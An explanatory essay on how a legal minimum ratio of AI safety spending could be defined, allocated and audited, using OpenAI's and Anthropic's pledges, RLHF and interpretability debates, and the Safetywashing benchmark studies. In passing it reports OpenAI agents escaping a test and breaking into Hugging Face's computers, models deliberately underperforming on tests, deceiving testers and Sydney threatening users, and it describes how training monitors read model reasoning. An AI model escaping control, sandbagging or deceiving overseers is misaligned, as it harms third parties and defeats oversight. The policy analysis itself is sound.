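# Classifying, allocating and auditing AI safety spending under a legal minimum ratio

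## What would a safety-spending ratio require, and who has proposed one?

A safety-spending ratio is a rule that would oblige a company developing advanced artificial intelligence to devote at least a fixed share of its resources to safety. The numerator is qualifying spending, meaning the spending that the rule accepts as safety. The denominator, or base, is a defined total such as all research spending. Writing Q for qualifying spending, B for the base and m for the legal minimum, the rule is

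$$\frac{Q}{B} \ge m$$

No government appears to have enacted a minimum safety-spending ratio for AI. Researchers have called for one as a voluntary commitment, and a California state senator has announced a bill that would make one compulsory.

### Frontier developers and their safety work

The companies in question are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training means passing huge amounts of data through a model on thousands of specialised chips while an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. The industry calls the use of those chips compute and measures it in money, chip-hours or arithmetic operations. California's main AI safety statute, SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency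 in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, sorts a frontier developer's compute into three uses: serving customers, capability research, which makes models more able, and safety research, which makes them less likely to cause harm. All three compete for the same chips. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, starts his model with 50 percent of compute going to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. He assumed these figures rather than measuring them at any company, but they are convenient for working out what a ratio would do.

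One form of safety work is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which people rate or compare a model's answers. The developer trains a second model to predict those ratings, then trains the original model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Developers use RLHF to teach a chatbot to decline dangerous requests, and also to follow instructions and hold a useful conversation.

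Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model when it produces an output. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that larger models are harder to interpret, and that developers can so far test them only by trial and error.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations test for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or social manipulation, and others for a tendency to use them. An evaluation can show that a model has an ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one, because the ability may appear in a slightly different setting or after further training.

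### Four choices a law must make

A safety-spending ratio can measure money, staff or compute, and the choice can change the result severalfold. For example, a hypothetical developer that spends $8 billion a year on research compute and $2 billion on research staff could have a safety share of 15 percent by staff cost, 3 percent by compute and 5.4 percent by total spending. Measuring money combines salaries and chips in one total, but makes the ratio depend on the prices of both. A compute ratio leaves out staff, which some proposals accept. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants minimum shares of compute to go to customers and to transparent safety research.

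**The base.** In Gan's starting allocation, safety is 5 percent of all compute but 9.1 percent of research compute (5 parts in 55). The base also affects how a developer can comply. Suppose the law demands one third of research compute. The developer can move 13.3 points from capability research to safety, which leaves the base at 55. If it takes the compute from customers instead, the base grows along with the numerator, and the transfer x has to satisfy

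$$\frac{Q+x}{B+x} = m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{mB-Q}{1-m}$$

which comes to 20 points. There is a further route. The developer can leave safety research at 5 points, cut capability research from 50 to 10 and give the freed compute to customers. Five parts in fifteen is one third, and the developer complies without a single extra hour of safety work. Some advocates of slower AI development would welcome that result, but it is a different policy from the one the rule's name suggests.

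If the base is all compute, a developer can no longer change the ratio by moving chips between customers and capability research. The same percentage also becomes much harder to meet, so a percentage means very little unless its base is known. In Gan's allocation, giving safety one third of all compute would take an additional 28.3 percentage points of compute.

A safety-spending ratio needs a defined measurement period, because frontier developers' compute grows quickly and a share measured on one day can differ greatly from a share measured over a year. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months. At that rate, a developer that set aside 5 percent of its compute for safety on 1 January, and then held that amount constant, would be giving safety 1.25 percent by the end of December and about 2.3 percent over the year as a whole. To keep the share at 5 percent, it would have to increase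 its safety compute as fast as its total compute. The ratio also needs careful drafting because a commitment can refer to a stock fixed at one date, as OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" did.

Another question is whether the minimum should stay the same from year to year. Gan finds that safety compute taken from customers should generally come early, because knowledge gained early reduces more of the later danger. He also finds that committing in advance to a constant share is only slightly worse than the best rule he tested, except where safety work also advances capability. These results come from a scenario built on judgments about risk, so it seems unwise to use them to set an actual percentage. The exception still matters because most disputes over a ratio are likely to be about dual-use work, which makes a model both safer and more capable or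 saleable.

A safety-spending ratio would have to specify whether it covers a whole company or only its AI laboratory. Alphabet, which owns Google, pays for research on self-driving cars as well as on language models, and a ratio applied to all its research would include both. A ratio applied only to its AI laboratory would require someone to define what belongs to the laboratory and to price the chips and services it exchanges with the rest of the company. SB 53 addresses a simpler version of this problem. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, using a threshold of $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, and counts affiliates' revenue toward that threshold. This stops a company from escaping the threshold by splitting itself up. Counting affiliates would have a less predictable effect on a ratio, because they can add to the base, to qualifying spending or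 to both.

### The one-third proposal

The best-known figure comes from a paper that first appeared in October 2023 and was published in *Science* on 20 May 2024. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern machine learning, wrote it with colleagues including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In the *Science* version, they ask large technology companies and public research funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on a list of research challenges and on ensuring safety and ethical use.

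The list is broad and covers two groups of challenges. The first concerns making AI reliably safe: overseeing models that can produce false but convincing output, making them behave predictably in new situations, understanding their inner workings, reducing bias, and preparing for failures that researchers have so far seen only in theory or in the laboratory. The second concerns governance and limiting harm, including evaluations, assessing risk in society at large, and defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks, influence operations and biological threats. A company that sold a cyber-defence product could fairly argue that developing it belonged on this list.

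Bengio and colleagues describe one third as comparable to what companies and funders spend on AI capabilities. If a research budget covered only safety and capabilities, one third for safety would leave twice as much for capabilities, so the description fits only if roughly another third of the budget goes to neither. They do not derive the figure, and they support the claim that safety is neglected with an estimate that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety. A share of publications cannot be converted into a share of budgets, because one training run may cost more than hundreds of papers. The proposal therefore lacks a measure of how much is currently spent on safety.

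It is also an appeal, not a draft law. The paper recommends that governments mandate incident reporting, access for outside auditors, legal liability and safety cases (structured arguments by which a developer shows that its risks are acceptable), but it does not recommend a compulsory spending share. Its signatories seem to have meant one third as a statement of priorities, and it can still serve as one, but a legislator who borrowed the number would have to supply nearly all of the definitions.

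### The Frontier AI Safety Act

Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator in California, has proposed a Frontier AI Safety Act. It would require major AI developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report those investments publicly and undergo independent verification, according to *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*, a report by the local public radio station KALW. Becker announced the bill around the start of October 2026, in the week that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed for its stock-market listing. He compared AI to an aeroplane with a 10 percent chance of crashing, which is an argument for more safety work but not a basis for choosing a percentage.

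It is unclear whether Becker had introduced the bill when KALW reported on it, because the headline puts its introduction in the future while the text puts it in the past. The headline is probably right. In *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, Leathley (2026) reports that on 27 October Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, promised a package of AI bills "as soon as we are back in session". If the legislature was not sitting in October, Becker had most likely announced his bill without filing it. No bill number, text, percentage or set of definitions appears to have become public by the start of December 2026.

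California bills ordinarily take effect the following January (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*), and an earlier date usually requires a two-thirds vote or a special legislative vehicle. A bill passed in 2027 would therefore normally bind developers from January 2028.

The phrase "a percentage of their research" leaves the main choice open. It could refer to research spending, staff or compute, for which the invented developer above would report 5.4, 15 and 3 percent respectively. Becker planned a two-day forum with AI experts to explore what safety research is under way and what gaps remain, which suggests that he was still gathering the facts a definition would depend on.

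| | Bengio and colleagues | Becker's bill, as KALW describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | One third | Not public |
| Qualifying work | Listed research challenges, plus safety and ethical use | "Safety", with no public definition |
| Unit | Money | Unclear |
| Base | AI research and development budget | Research |
| Period | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who is covered | Major technology companies and public funders | Major AI developers |
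| Force | Voluntary | Legal duty, with public reporting and independent verification |

### What the law requires now

Existing American laws on frontier AI regulate developers' disclosures and risk management, but not their spending. SB 53's six main duties cover safety frameworks, risk assessments, transparency reports, incident reports, internal whistleblower channels and notices to employees of their rights. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois together as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California also has laws on AI auditors, but Moses finds nothing in them that requires a developer to hire one.

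Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on 1 December that the shape of any federal effort was still unclear.

One of the competing federal proposals is relevant to the base of a ratio, though it sets no minimum share. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework behind Anthropic's draft bill would cover developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. A statute with that threshold would need to define "AI research" spending, and a later ratio could use the same definition. But a threshold is much easier to apply than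 a ratio. A company that spends $6 billion on research can be wrong by $1 billion and still know that the law covers it, whereas the same error in the base of a ratio could decide whether it has met its minimum.

Mandated spending ratios exist in other industries. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, US health insurers must generally spend at least 80 or 85 percent of premium income, depending on the market, on medical care and quality improvement, and must pay rebates to customers if they fall short.

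### Three problems for an AI ratio

An AI ratio would need rules for classifying, allocating and verifying spending. Classification means deciding which work counts. For example, RLHF that teaches a model to refuse help with a weapon also tends to make the assistant more saleable, and a rule has to count all, part or none of that work. Gan thinks it is harder to tell safety research from capability research than to detect compute, and adds that legitimate safety research can itself advance capability.

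Once everyone agrees that some of the work qualifies as safety work, accountants must still decide how much of the shared cost to allocate to it. A single training run may serve both a safety purpose and a commercial one, use a cluster that also serves customers, and involve engineers who divide their week between teams. Accountants could count only the incremental cost, which is what the safety purpose added to a run that would have happened anyway. They could also count the stand-alone cost, which is what the safety work would have cost if done by itself. The two figures can differ widely, and a developer close to its minimum would have an incentive to prefer the larger.

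Verification means establishing that the reported figure is true. The developer holds the payroll, project descriptions and records of chip use, and it gains from relabelling, which means reporting existing or unrelated spending as safety without changing the work. An outside examiner would need access to those records and enough technical knowledge to recognise a capability project labelled as safety. The examiner would also need definitions precise enough that two competent people would calculate roughly the same ratio from the same records.

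## What have AI companies' own pledges and claims shown?

OpenAI made the best-known voluntary commitment to devote a set share of resources to safety on 5 July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than humans, and pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to solving that problem. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). People outside OpenAI could not work out from the announcement how much compute it had pledged.

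### The terms of the 20 percent pledge

The base was the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI gave no amount and did not explain "secured", which could mean chips it already owned or rented, or could include capacity that suppliers had agreed to deliver later. In either case the base stayed fixed while the company's total compute went on growing. If a developer sets aside a fraction a of its first year's compute in every year, and its total compute grows by a factor g each year, the safety share in year n is

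$$\frac{a}{g^{\,n-1}}$$

If compute doubles every year, a fixed amount equal to 20 percent of the total in the first year falls to 2.5 percent in the fourth. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, the share falls to 0.3 percent.

The pledge also had no yearly schedule. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the figure. The pledge could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. The table applies these readings to a hypothetical developer that starts with 100 units of compute in the first year and doubles that amount every year.

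| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 80 units (5.3%) |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 20 units (1.3%) |
| 1 unit a year, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 20 units (1.3%) |
| For comparison: 20% of current compute | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 300 units (20%) |

A reader who overlooked "to date" would expect the amount of compute in the last row, which is fifteen times as much as in the two rows above it. The South China Morning Post omitted the phrase, describing the pledge as 20 per cent of the compute power that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could just as well refer to chips OpenAI had yet to obtain.

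OpenAI published no list of qualifying work. It described the new team's research as additional to its existing work on current models, including work on misuse, bias and disinformation, so the pledge apparently excluded that existing work. But it also expected "many teams to contribute", from developing new methods to scaling them up to deployment, which could bring in much of the company. The boundary was even harder to draw because OpenAI's central research goal was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level and then run it on vast amounts of compute. A model that can do alignment research at that level can probably do other AI research too, so OpenAI could have argued that a good part of its ordinary model training belonged to the project. In the announcement, OpenAI named no outside verifier and did not commit to reporting how much compute it had used.

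### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had resigned, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got its compute through the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but executives routinely turned the team down. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

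Kahn's sources were anonymous and said they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. They disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start.

This is fairly strong evidence that the team went without the compute it expected, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the pledge, because less than one of the four years had passed. On the loosest reading, OpenAI could still have kept the pledge by supplying most of the compute in the final year, which ends in July 2027, even if it went to other teams. A legal minimum with the same wording would be almost impossible to enforce before its last year.

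OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, but Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied publicly to Leike's criticism. They wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model", and emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical methods for future ones. Such testing resembles the work on current models that OpenAI treated in 2023 as additional to its pledge. In a New Yorker profile quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, Altman later explained his shifting commitments by saying that he works in an area "where things change extremely quickly". He has a point about the research, and a multi-year legal minimum would need a procedure for revising the list of qualifying work. However, a company could meet almost any percentage if it were free to revise the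 list itself.

### OpenAI's claim of 5 to 10 percent

*OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026) summarises an interview that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave to MIT Technology Review in September 2026. Chen said that OpenAI had shifted between 5 and 10 percent of its computing resources from training new models to safety work, especially monitoring. That July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI models that act through software tools, escaped from a test and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI now monitors all its training runs. Specialised language models read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and human reviewers sort the alerts.

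Chen's 5 to 10 percent is probably a share of OpenAI's total compute, but he may have meant only the compute used for training. If a developer used 40 of its 100 units of compute for training, 5 to 10 percent would be 5 to 10 units on the first reading and 2 to 4 on the second. Chen also described an increase without giving the starting level. If safety had 1 percent of all compute before the increase, it would now have 6 to 11 percent, and if it had 10 percent, it would now have 15 to 20. His claim therefore cannot show whether OpenAI would meet a given minimum.

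It is also unclear how long the shift will last. OpenAI had announced a pause in training its latest models days before the interview appeared. A developer that pauses training has spare chips, so its safety share may rise during the pause and fall afterwards.

The main item that counts as safety spending is monitoring, and OpenAI has published a separate estimate of the compute it uses. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported a figure of 20 percent, which is easy to confuse with the 2023 pledge but has a different base. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute used for the inference being monitored, though the amount varies a lot with the workload. Inference means running a model to produce output, which happens during some kinds of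 training as well as when customers use the model. Xataka stresses that OpenAI is not claiming to devote 20 percent of its chips, budget or researchers to alignment, although Xataka's own headline refers to AI companies devoting 20 percent of their resources to the problem.

The monitoring estimate allows a rough test of Chen's claim. If he meant total compute and monitoring accounted for the whole shift, the monitored inference would have to use 25 to 50 percent of OpenAI's compute, since a fifth of that is 5 to 10 percent. That is possible, given that OpenAI requires monitoring for reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations of its more capable models, and for all inference with its flagship model, Astra. Confirming it would take internal records of how much compute each of those activities uses.

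Monitoring would fit poorly in a safety-spending ratio even with good records. A developer that runs twice as many risky agents needs roughly twice as much monitoring, so it would report more safety compute. If it found a way to catch the same misbehaviour with less compute, it would report less. OpenAI's system already saves compute this way, using lightweight detectors to scan a model's internal activity and more capable AI agents only for suspicious cases. Part of the new compute may also go to a control that should have been in place already. OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring models during training, according to New York Times reporting cited by MIT Technology Review.

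An outsider could check some of this, though probably not the percentage. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's description of their access, which covers saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. The description does not include compute budgets or personnel records. The assessors may learn whether the monitoring works, which is arguably more useful to know than its share of compute. They may still be unable to confirm that OpenAI moved 5 to 10 percent.

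Apollo, which will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, also faces limits on what it can publish. It can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues it falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

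### Anthropic's reassigned staff and delayed training

Anthropic described its safety effort in terms of staff and time. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay published on 30 November 2026 that it had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others. Most of the first group came from the reinforcement learning, pre-training (the initial stage of training) and inference teams. Anthropic also postponed the pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January.

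These figures come without a total to compare them with. One hundred people would be 10 percent of a technical staff of 1,000 but 2 percent of a staff of 5,000. The reassignment would amount to about 12 staff-years of work if all 100 returned to their old teams after six weeks, and 100 staff-years if they stayed for a year. An auditor could confirm the transfers fairly easily from personnel records, but would find it harder to establish how much each engineer's work had changed, since someone who made models run efficiently for customers might now do much the same for a monitoring system.

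Some of the work, particularly security, would also be hard to classify. Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A stolen model could do great harm, which is a good reason to count the clusters as safety. But the clusters also protect the company's most valuable property, and Anthropic plans to move more research into similar environments to keep its algorithms secret. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and a bank might do similar work without calling it AI safety.

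Anthropic has shown that a developer can give outsiders access to sensitive records. It let METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, review internal data and interview staff, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This review estimated the pace of capability research, and a similar review of safety staffing would need different records.

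### Why lost revenue is not safety spending

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei referred to "costly delays" in launching models. Revenue lost to a delay is a real cost to the developer's owners, but the developer does not pay it to anyone, and it buys no research, staff time or chips. It is also harder to audit than a payment, which can be checked against an invoice. An auditor would have to estimate how well an unreleased model would have sold against unknown competitors, and how much of the revenue would arrive later.

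Counting such losses could overwhelm the ratio. Suppose a developer spends $300 million of a $6 billion research budget on safety, which is 5 percent. It then delays a model and estimates the lost revenue at $3 billion. If the law let it add that estimate to both qualifying spending and the base, its ratio would become

$$\frac{0.3+3}{6+3} \approx 37\%$$

and it would pass the one-third minimum that Bengio and colleagues proposed with no change in its safety work. The loss may also be hard to demonstrate. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's essay, and although a one-day movement can have many causes, it does not suggest that investors expected the delay to do much damage.

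A delay can involve safety spending, such as the salaries of people who improve safeguards while training is delayed. Rent on idle chips is more doubtful as safety spending, because the developer pays for the chips but nobody uses them for safety work.

Delaying a training run from November to January can also change the base by moving much of its cost into the next calendar year. If the developer above had planned to spend $1 billion on the run in the first year, and could avoid paying for the chips until January, its safety share for that year would rise from 5 to 6 percent. The postponed cost would lower the following year's share. A law could reduce this effect by averaging the ratio over several years.

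None of this makes delays less valuable. The Next Web reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has argued that a slowdown should last long enough for a developer to meet a safety standard, rather than for a fixed period. Amodei has made a similar commitment, saying that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. A regulator would do better to judge such a commitment by whether Anthropic meets the standard than to convert it into dollars of safety spending.

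### Outside estimates of safety effort

Researchers without access to company records have often had to rely on publications. In 2024, Delaney, Guest and Williams collected safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and sorted them by research approach. Such a review can show which problems companies publish on and which they neglect. It largely misses monitoring, security and other operational work that seldom leads to a paper. It can also overstate safety's share of a company's research if the company publishes its safety findings but keeps its capability findings secret.

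A safety team's papers are poor evidence of its resources. In December 2023, for example, OpenAI's Superalignment team published experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one. That result would have counted in OpenAI's favor in a tally of papers, but one of Kahn's sources said that a lack of compute was holding back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Newer indexes grade companies instead of counting their papers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts assesses companies' safety practices. The experts can consider the quality of a company's plans, which a spending figure doesn't measure, but their grades depend heavily on what the company chooses to disclose. The grades also can't be used to work out what share of compute or staff went to safety.

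Financial accounts are more promising, although so far they separate spending on customers from spending on research better than they separate safety spending from capability spending. Gan calculates from one frontier developer's 2026 accounts that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers, but had to assume a figure for the part that went to safety.

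## Does interpretability, RLHF or evaluation work count as safety?

Accountants cannot separate safety spending from other research spending until someone decides which work counts as safety. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* predicts that a regulator would find this very difficult, partly because developers know much more about their own projects than the regulator does and because most research will probably mix safety and capability work. The main disputes are over RLHF, interpretability and evaluations. Security, monitoring and misuse filters raise a further problem because they are mostly operations rather than research.

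### RLHF

RLHF began as research on alignment, the problem of getting AI models to pursue the goals their developers intend. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, gives its history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He wanted to train models on people's judgments of the models' actions, but most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought they would be too expensive to collect. OpenAI's first experiments succeeded in 2017, and a larger team then applied the method to language models. Others at the company turned it into a production technique, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022.

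The case for counting RLHF as safety is that it reduces harmful answers and that more ambitious methods build on it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, which summarises a review of the method's weaknesses, reports that Christiano called RLHF a "basic solution" that would make harder alignment problems easier to work on. One such method is debate, in which AI models argue opposing sides to help a person judge an answer they could not assess alone.

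The case against counting RLHF as safety work is that it helped turn language models into a mass-market product. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Oliver Habryka argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that this added around $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because people had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well, and that someone would have developed RLHF eventually.

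They came closer to agreeing once they compared numbers. Habryka had meant total AI investment, which he guessed was $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, and Christiano said he would probably accept an increase of 2 to 5 percent on that scale. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought very advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka thought eight to sixteen. Habryka pointed to Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in early 2023. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its failure as evidence that RLHF was commercially essential. If he is right, though, Sydney is also evidence that RLHF makes chatbots behave better.

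This is a discouraging precedent for any law that depends on a project's net effect. Two people who knew the history well gave estimates that differed several-fold, and an auditor would have to make similar judgments about current projects without hindsight.

It may be easier to divide RLHF by the problem it addresses. Christiano himself rejects the idea that all progress on RLHF is progress on alignment. He favours work on rare, very high-stakes failures, on tasks whose results people cannot easily check, and on cases where a model appears to have information that it leaves out of its answers. A law could count RLHF aimed at these problems and exclude training that only makes a chatbot more helpful, but this division would be hard to apply because a single training run often does both.

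### Interpretability

Interpretability has a stronger claim to count as safety work, because a model that deceives its testers may give acceptable answers, and looking inside it may be one of the few ways to detect the deception. Interpretability also has practical uses in safety, such as the lightweight detectors in OpenAI's monitoring system.

The objection to counting interpretability as safety work is that understanding how a model works may help people build a better one. In 2022, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere designed a language-model architecture called H3 around two simple recall tasks. One of the tasks came from "induction heads", a mechanism that Anthropic's interpretability researchers had found inside existing models. Anthropic had published that finding, so everyone could use it, but a developer could also keep such findings to itself and use them to improve its next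 model.

It is unclear how often safety research also improves capabilities. Christiano argues that capability gains from safety research are usually a small part of total progress, because relatively few people do such research and they are not trying to speed AI up. He accepts that the details of a particular case can show otherwise. It seems reasonable to count interpretability as safety by default and exclude projects whose plans aim to improve performance, such as a study of why a model makes arithmetic mistakes.

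### Evaluations

A developer cannot know whether a model is dangerous without testing it, and any rule that restricts models above a certain level of ability depends on such tests. But researchers also need tests to find out which training methods work, and the same test can serve both purposes. GPQA is a benchmark (a standard set of test items with a scoring rule) made up of graduate-level science questions. Its creators hoped it would help researchers study how people can supervise AI models that know more than they do, so *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) included it among the safety benchmarks it examined. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), however, used it to measure general knowledge.

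Elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model can give, causes a similar problem. Testers who want to know how much harm a model could do give it tools, better instructions and sometimes extra training. The AI Futures Project suggests training models on AI research tasks to catch any that deliberately underperform when tested for that ability. This training may also make the model better at AI research, and the developer's other teams could reuse the technique.

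A law could classify evaluations by how the developer uses the results, and count one as safety only if the developer had written down in advance which results would delay or restrict a release. This would exclude some useful exploratory testing, but it would also exclude the routine tests that researchers run to compare versions of a model.

### Security, monitoring and misuse filters

Security work such as Anthropic's restricted clusters both guards against a dangerous theft and protects trade secrets. The AI Futures Project believes that American developers are far from able to keep out a national government's hackers, which strengthens the case for counting security work as safety. A law would also have to define security. Ren and colleagues use the word for a model's resistance to malicious prompts and its lack of weapons knowledge, which have little to do with restricting access to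 computers.

The AI Futures Project treats run-time monitoring as a legitimate use of safety compute, but monitoring could crowd out research. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent extra compute. At that rate, a developer whose monitored inference took 30 of its 100 units of compute would use another 6 for monitoring, and could meet a 5 percent minimum without doing any safety research. A law could prevent this by setting separate minimums for research and operations. If it allows operating costs in the numerator, it should also include them in the denominator.

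Misuse filters block or flag requests for help with, for example, a biological weapon. Most of the benefit goes to people outside the company, and a strict filter can drive away paying customers, so the case for counting filters as safety spending is fairly strong. But the same software may enforce copyright rules or protect the company's brand. Work that makes filters less strict is even harder to classify. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that models that do well at refusing harmful requests tend to do badly on tests of needless refusal. Reducing needless refusals improves the product, but it may also persuade customers to accept a filter they would otherwise avoid.

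### The Safetywashing study

Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, tried to settle such disputes by measurement. They define safetywashing as presenting work as safety research when it does not improve safety more than it improves a model's other properties. They consider verbal arguments a poor way to tell the difference, so they checked whether scores on safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable.

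They began with 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They arranged the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. If $B_{ij}$ is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j and $v_j$ is that benchmark's weight, the model's capability score is

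$$c_i = \sum_{j} B_{ij}\,v_j$$

This single number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among the 26 chat models in the study. For each safety benchmark, the researchers calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' safety and capability scores. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and is 100 percent if they are identical and −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other.

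As a rough guide to what counts as high, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. The researchers treated anything below 40 percent as low. In the selection of their results below, every benchmark is scored so that a higher number means a safer model.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
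| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Hard science questions, for research on supervision | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Bias in ambiguous situations | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | HarmBench | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

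Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks closely track general capability, so a developer could raise its safety scores just by training a larger model. The results also suggest treating RLHF's aims separately, because benchmarks of whether people like a model's answers behave much like capability benchmarks, while benchmarks of whether it resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards) do not.

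The study excluded interpretability because the field lacked well-established benchmarks. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the individual percentages may not hold for current ones.

### Newer studies

Other audits have followed the study's example. *Frontier Lag* (2026), for instance, examines how academic papers misstate AI capabilities. Researchers have also revisited the first study's question with newer models and different methods.

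Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. They found that several kinds of safety benchmark, including those for ethics and bias, correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. Benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked different models as safest, and for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations between them were frequently close to zero or negative. The findings held when the researchers analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

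Desai and colleagues found that, among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, whether two benchmarks both used an AI model to grade free-form answers predicted their agreement better than whether they shared a subject. They also found that accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, tracks reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracks other bias benchmarks. They add that weak agreement need not mean the tests are bad, since "bias" or "refusal" may cover several different things.

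Wang and colleagues examined four benchmarks for AI agents, including R-Judge, in which a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether each is safe. The correlation between R-Judge results and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, depended on the scoring method. It was 0.71 for a measure that gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model correctly recognised. The second correlation was 0.85 when the researchers had tested nine models and fell to 0.16 when they had tested twenty.

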